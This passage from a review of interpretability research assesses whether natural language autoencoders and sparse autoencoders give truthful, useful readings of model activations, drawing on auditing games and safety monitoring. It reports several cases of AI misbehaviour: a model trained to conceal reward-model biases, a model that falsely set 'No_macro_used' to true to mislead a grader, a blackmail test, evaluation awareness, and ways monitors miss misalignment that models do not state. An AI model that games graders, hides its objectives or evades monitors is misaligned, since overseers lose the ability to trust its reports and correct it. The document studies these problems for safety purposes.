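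They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, though it might be expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more.

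Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the share of unsupported claims rose and the writing got worse as reconstruction improved. An index combining these two problems correlated with variance explained at 0.78 to 0.96. A rise in variance explained therefore can't be taken as a sign that false claims are becoming rarer. The correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more false claims, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

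In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the passage contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. Not all of these claims are false, since the count includes claims for which the passage gives no evidence. One passage gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was revealing a real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

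A language model that had not seen the passage used the same descriptions to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently get most details wrong and still distinguish one passage from others.

### An NLA that starts from false text

Researchers in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested whether the text used for the warm start has to be true. They used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 documents. The control began with Claude's usual answers. For the other NLA, they asked Claude to identify the same features but then write related statements that were entirely false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the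 14th century. The rest of the training was the same.

The researchers then ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and scored each one for truth, with partial credit.

| | Control | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's text, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained by the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the passage, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
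| Claims true of the passage, finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed all but 0.02 of the gap in reconstruction score, but the finished NLA with the false start still made less than a tenth as many true claims as the control. This comparison is close to the test that Borsboom and colleagues' theory of validity suggests, in which a researcher changes whether explanations are true and checks whether the score changes.

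The control's claims became less accurate during training, so the experiment compares a mostly wrong NLA with an almost entirely wrong one and doesn't show how an NLA with mostly true claims would score. The model was also small and fairly old, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims. That NLA explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either NLA in the experiment, though scores for different models are hard to compare.

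Two other runs show what reinforcement learning does remove. In one, the researchers ended every one of Claude's answers with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add the sentence, then dropped it completely within 100 of about 780 training steps. In the other, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into its descriptions. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and to 0.6% after 200. A sentence that never varies carries no information about the activation and uses up part of the 150-token limit. Training on reconstruction therefore removes text that is irrelevant to the activation, but false text can survive if it varies with the activation in a way that helps reconstruction.

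### What the reconstructor could be using

One explanation for the 0.68 is that a few true fragments are enough to reconstruct the activation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and both NLAs learned to do the same. When a passage broke off mid-word at "exer", both got the fragment right and invented nearly everything else. The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models write three paragraphs, the last about the final token. Earlier work found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing both of the others hardly affects it. When the MATS researchers trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's answers, it reached 0.67.

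Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor to predict another Qwen model's activations from only the last 12 tokens of the passage, without a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA. A description could therefore get much of the score just by repeating the end of the text.

The other explanation is that the false claims carry information. If an NLA regularly mentions made-up Portuguese villages for passages about crafts and made-up Japanese monasteries for passages about food, a reconstructor can learn that the villages signal crafts and the monasteries signal food. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small synthetic experiments where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the NLA used false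 wording that its reconstructor depended on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements kept their effect.

It is less clear that large NLAs do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and variance explained fell only slightly. That is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But a false claim about a Portuguese village keeps its meaning in French, so the test cannot rule out a code made of false content. Denamganaï's test with an outside reconstructor found no sign of a private code in the NLA for a Qwen model, but some sign of one in the NLA for a Gemma model.

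True fragments and general subject matter probably explain more of the score than codes do. Dingeto also took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA's descriptions and replaced each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably changed the reconstruction. The true figure may be higher, because in a related check the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions still allowed good reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so reconstruction seems to depend more on a description's general vocabulary than on any particular claim.

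### Identifying a state without describing its role

Claims about what the model is doing matter more to an auditor than claims about the passage. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction gives no support to claims about the model's processing, because a reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the state it should rebuild.

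Their example is a description that lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The words identify the state, and the claim about its role may add nothing useful for reconstructing it. Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector. Altering the state and observing the model's replies could distinguish between the two claims.

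Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion results in the same way. They argue that if the reconstructor were sensitive to truth itself, related and unrelated falsehoods should matter equally. Instead, claims matter more the closer they are to the passage, and true claims are on average the closest. All the deleted claims were about the passage, so the experiment didn't test claims about a state's role.

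Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that seems to answer this objection. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese", and computed

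edit direction = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

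Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the direction may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Their next experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told the model that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of one token in the system prompt to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, without naming any number for the model to repeat. Adding the resulting direction to the activation at that token produced odd answers much more often than adding a random direction.

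Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer, and that all three would respond the same way to the edit. They add that the change in the model's output tested the description, and that a false description of the same region of activation space would have scored just as well.

They are right about the score, but the experiment deserves more credit. The description implied that changing the reward would change the answer, and that prediction could have failed. The experiment doesn't show how much the verbaliser contributed, because a researcher could get a similar direction by typing two sentences about rewards and penalties into the reconstructor, without reading any activation. A useful control would make the same edit at a token where the NLA's description did not include the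 reward. The result is also fragile, since it depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld propose a procedure based on the same method. An auditor would edit one claim about a state's role and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the score would not support the claim. If it changed, the auditor would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changed as the claim implied.

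### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes, which are true more often than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a passage, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true.

They also treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the one plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. In another case, the model reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model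 had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

These checks are convincing because a false hypothesis would probably have failed them. They can't show how often themes are wrong, which would require checking a random sample. Šekrst and Geld also point out that such checks are hardest to find where auditors most want an NLA, such as when a production model may have a hidden objective and nobody knows the right answer.

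Changes to training may make the descriptions more reliable. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could confirm, but only for the last 50 steps. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA's descriptions mentioned artificially inserted concepts less often. When they had rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims mainly because they became vague.

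Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task because the usual one can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. With no description, a reconstructor that guesses east has a squared error of 0 if the activation points east, 4 if west, and 2 if north or south, for an average of 2. The truthful description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the error is then either 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the verbaliser gains nothing by supplying it. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. Ruling out north and south then helps. Contradicted and unsupported claims still made up 61% to 73% of all claims, compared with 78% to 84% for ordinary NLAs on the same models, and the descriptions were about as informative.

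### True of the passage or true of the model

All these truth rates compare descriptions with the passage, which is only a proxy for what the model computed. A claim can be true of the passage but false of the activation, because the verbaliser is a language model and may infer a likely detail that the activation doesn't contain. Conversely, in the Russian case, a judge who saw only the English message would have marked "the user is a Russian speaker" as unsupported, yet the model seemed to have assumed it. Training an NLA to make only claims that the passage supports could remove such findings.

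Denamganaï tested both kinds of truth. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A judge ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for the Qwen model and about 25% for the Gemma model. Given the transcript instead, it scored at least 92%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

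The question about processing was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript alone could not settle this, but running the model again without the hint could. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of what the probe had found.

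## Do higher scores predict success at alignment tasks?

An interpretability score has criterion validity if it predicts success at tasks such as steering a model, detecting harmful requests or finding a hidden objective. Researchers have found a weak link between auto-interpretation scores and success at steering, but have hardly tested the link for the other tasks. Most studies instead compare a high-scoring tool with a simpler method. This is a fair test of the tool, but it can't show whether a higher-scoring tool would have done better.

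### Ninety SAEs and how well they steer

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). They scored each SAE on auto-interpretation, using SAEBench on 1,000 latents, and on steering, using 100 of those latents.

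To steer with a latent, they added a multiple of its decoder direction v to the activation:

x_steered = x + α m v

Here m is a scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and α is the strength of the intervention. The model then answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. Wang and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best of six strengths and five others to measure the score.

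Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The SAE with the better labels was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The link was strongest for sparse SAEs:

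| Active latents per token | Correlation between auto-interpretation and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is statistically significant, so the negative values are weak evidence that the link reverses. The correlation of −0.20 for Gated SAEs is also weak evidence of a reversal. The other four designs had correlations between 0.32 and 0.42. Within each language model, the correlation was positive, from 0.22 to 0.46, so differences between the models don't explain the overall result.

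Some of the agreement may arise because both scores depend on machine-written descriptions of the latents. An inaccurate description could make the judge's predictions fail in one test and make the judge look for the wrong concept in the other. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled of two latents in the same SAE is better for steering.

### Choosing latents by their effects

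In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that earlier steering results were poor because researchers chose the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it, and find that few latents do both well. Filtering out latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold. This fits Anthropic's finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

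Wang and colleagues tested this selection method on their own SAEs and added another, based on a quantity they call token confidence. It is the average negative log probability of the k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ ln p(t)

They amplified one latent at a time and preferred those that raised or lowered C the most. The table gives average steering scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
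|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by Arad and colleagues' method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 52.5% over Arad and colleagues' method, but the scores in the table imply about 30%. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best, which may have inflated the gain. Still, both methods clearly beat using all the latents, and neither needs an accurate label.

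Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's auto-interpretation score and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. This shows only that auto-interpretation scores don't predict which SAEs gain most from selection. The scores could still predict how well SAEs steer afterwards. If selection roughly doubled every SAE's steering score, the best SAEs at steering would mostly stay the best, and auto-interpretation scores would predict steering about as well as before.

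### SAEs against simpler methods

Even well-chosen latents can do worse than methods that need no dictionary. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma Scope SAEs with several such methods on two Gemma models. For steering, SAEs averaged about 0.17 out of 2, difference-in-means about 0.24, and asking for the concept in the prompt about 0.89. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and adds the result to the model's activations.

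*AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept, measured by how often it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. Difference-in-means ranked the pair correctly about 94% of the time and SAEs about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose each latent instead of relying on its published label, SAE detection rose to about 92%, but steering did not improve. Poor labels therefore explain most of the gap in detection but not the gap in steering.

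In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions where they should have an advantage. They trained classifiers on 113 datasets with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. A classifier that uses a few meaningful latents might cope better with these problems than one that can use every direction in the activation. SAE classifiers won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers and picking the most promising method for each dataset did not consistently improve the results. SAEs also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and faulty labels, but the researchers found simple methods that did the same.

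In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

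In one of the team's controls, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ also did worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activation x. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder to read. Variance explained would hardly show this, because it averages over all the variance in the activations. As a result, the team reduced its work on SAEs but kept them as one tool among others.

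Since then, some researchers have returned to the model's own neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A neuron is part of the model and has no reconstruction error, so its usefulness can't depend on a good reconstruction score.

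### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) respond to the negative results. In all the comparisons above, the researcher names the concept in advance. Someone who already has examples of harmful requests can train a probe for that concept, so an SAE, which was trained for something else, adds little. But nobody could use a probe for harmful intent to discover that a model is also biased toward chocolate in recipes. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to specify in advance. A social scientist, for example, could use them to form hypotheses about what distinguishes headlines that attract readers, then test those hypotheses on new data.

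The argument explains the pattern of results well, and it changes which score matters. For discovery, a latent needs a label good enough to suggest the right hypothesis, and it may not matter if the latent misses many cases. But discovery usually has simple baselines too, such as asking a language model to read two sets of texts and propose how they differ. SAEs still have to beat these baselines, and audits are the best place to test whether they do, because the auditor does not know what is wrong with the model.

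### Audits with a planted flaw

Anthropic ran a blind auditing game of this kind (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). One team trained a model to pursue whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not find it.

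This showed that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but the three teams also had the training data, which contained the answer in synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study catalogued 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and others later found that AI agents could solve the same task with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but not with one trained on data without those documents. The first SAE may have helped partly by letting the agents find text that described the biases.

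Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA only on generic text. They gave an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one or both of these tools and a way to talk to the suspect model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
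|---|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and read in its output that this was a case of known reward model biases. SAE latents identified individual biases, such as chocolate, but not what connected them. In the second row, where agents could search the pretraining data, they usually searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately, so the NLA was close to a distraction. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of biased behaviours that agents found in any condition.

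The wins are good evidence that the NLA is useful, but it is less clear how it produced the right answer. The verbaliser began as a copy of the suspect model, which had been trained on the documents. Given an activation about chocolate, it could have produced the Oxford study from what it learned in that training, even if the activation contained nothing about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves describe the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge. Still, the activation seems to matter, because an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which fits earlier evidence about where the model represents the general idea. A more direct test would run the same verbaliser on activations from a version of the model that was not trained on the documents.

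The grading rule also favours tools that put the answer into words. An earlier version had undervalued evidence from inside the model, so the researchers added a clause to credit it. A report could then win by showing that the model's internals label its behaviour as reward model bias. This seems reasonable, since the answer is so specific that an agent is unlikely to guess it. But the audit therefore doesn't separately test whether the NLA's text was true of the activation.

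*AuditBench* gives a broader comparison because its models have many different planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which did well when tested on their own often failed to help the investigating agent. This shows a failure of prediction more directly than any comparison with a baseline, because both tests involve the same tools and the same kind of hidden behaviour. A tool can reveal a clue that the agent does not recognise, or produce misleading clues that obscure it. Tools that look inside the suspect model sometimes helped, but the most effective ones used only its behaviour, by having other language models write varied prompts for it.

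### Does variance explained predict an NLA's usefulness?

There is some evidence that NLAs with higher scores perform better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested three NLAs at several points in training, on five tasks for which they could construct the right answer. Performance rose with variance explained, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task. Mentions of reward models in the auditing experiment also generally increased during training, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through.

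The link between variance explained and task success did not hold across models. The Opus 4.6 NLA explained less variance than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tasks. Opus 4.6 is more capable, and its NLA may describe things better for that reason, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. It does show that variance explained isn't a reliable way to decide which of two models has the more informative NLA.

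Variance explained was also a poor predictor of how well verbalisers would answer specific questions about activations after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned verbalisers from four points in training, and the one from the warm start, before any reinforcement learning, sometimes did better than later ones with higher variance explained.

### What success in an audit can't show

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In Anthropic's game, the model was trained on documents that named its flaw and described it in English, so there was an English description for a tool that produces English to find. A flaw that arises by accident in training may have no name anywhere. In *AuditBench*, agents had more success with models trained on documents about the hidden behaviour than with models trained on demonstrations of it, and less success when the models had been trained more thoroughly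 not to confess. Because success depended on how the behaviour was planted, success with planted flaws is a weak basis for predicting success with natural ones.

Some flaws may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the possibility that a model with a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger) can't describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. An auditing benchmark without such cases would overrate tools that rely on verbal descriptions.

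A tool can help auditors even if most of its statements are false. Suppose an NLA suggests ten possible flaws, one of which is real, and an auditor can test each in a minute by talking to the model. The auditor will find the real flaw within ten minutes. But the same tool would be dangerous as a monitor that blocks or reports a model based on a single description, because nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The absence of an alarm would not show that a model has no flaws either, because the tool may miss some.

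Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a miss in a safety test. Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it resorts to blackmail. Sometimes the model wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The NLA method flagged this awareness less often than the model stated it, partly because the researchers ran the NLA on only 50 random tokens from replies of several thousand and could easily miss a short remark. But even the descriptions for tokens right next to the remark showed no awareness. The researchers advise using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes that it is being tested.

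### The pragmatic view and its critics

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team made task performance its guiding principle, moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The paper recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and give quick empirical feedback. It also recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only when these fail. Curiosity-driven research is welcome if it has a time limit and is validated on a proxy task at the end.

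The record of SAEs is a strong argument for this approach. Researchers spent years improving the balance of sparsity and reconstruction, and then a fairly quick test on harmful requests showed that a linear probe did better than SAEs. If they had run such tests earlier, they might have noticed that improving the scores was not producing useful tools. Barez and colleagues list six research orientations, including pragmatic interpretability and an ambitious one that still aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

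*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. One of the proposal's own examples shows the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in an evaluation, apparently because it recognised that it was being evaluated. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then steered the model's activations to reduce this awareness. Defenders of the pragmatic view can fairly call this a success, since the team learned that the score was misleading without a full account of the model. But to interpret the steered model's behaviour, researchers have to know that the intervention removed the suspicion of a test and did not simply make the model behave worse. This claim about the causal role of the steering direction can be false even if the experiment gives a striking result.

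Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* why success on a task may leave such claims open. A translation model might be trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Suppose a neuron makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or "male", in which case it doesn't. Both explanations fit every example, and intervening on the neuron would change the translation either way. Only inputs that separate the two ideas, such as sentences about female doctors, can show which is right. Both explanations would score equally well on a proxy task built from the original data.

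A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, goes further and argues that task metrics will displace understanding altogether. Its example is the NLA, which can produce false descriptions of the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor and gives no way to trace which part of an activation led to a description. The post says researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving metrics. That choice seems unnecessary, because an auditor can use an NLA to get ideas and a slower method to check them, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they traced replies in the wrong language to faulty training data. The objection is stronger where no slower method exists to check the NLA.

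Those cases are becoming more important. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes it as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team now concentrates on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words.

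Researchers can check the outcome of the first of these tasks. If an explanation attributes a behaviour to certain training data, they can remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Monitoring often has no outcome they can check. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a script, used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. NLA descriptions indicated that it meant to mislead a grader. Anyone reading the script can see that the line is false, so a benchmark could score how often a monitor flags such scripts. It could not score the claim about the model's intention this way, and a monitor could flag every script correctly while being wrong about the intention.
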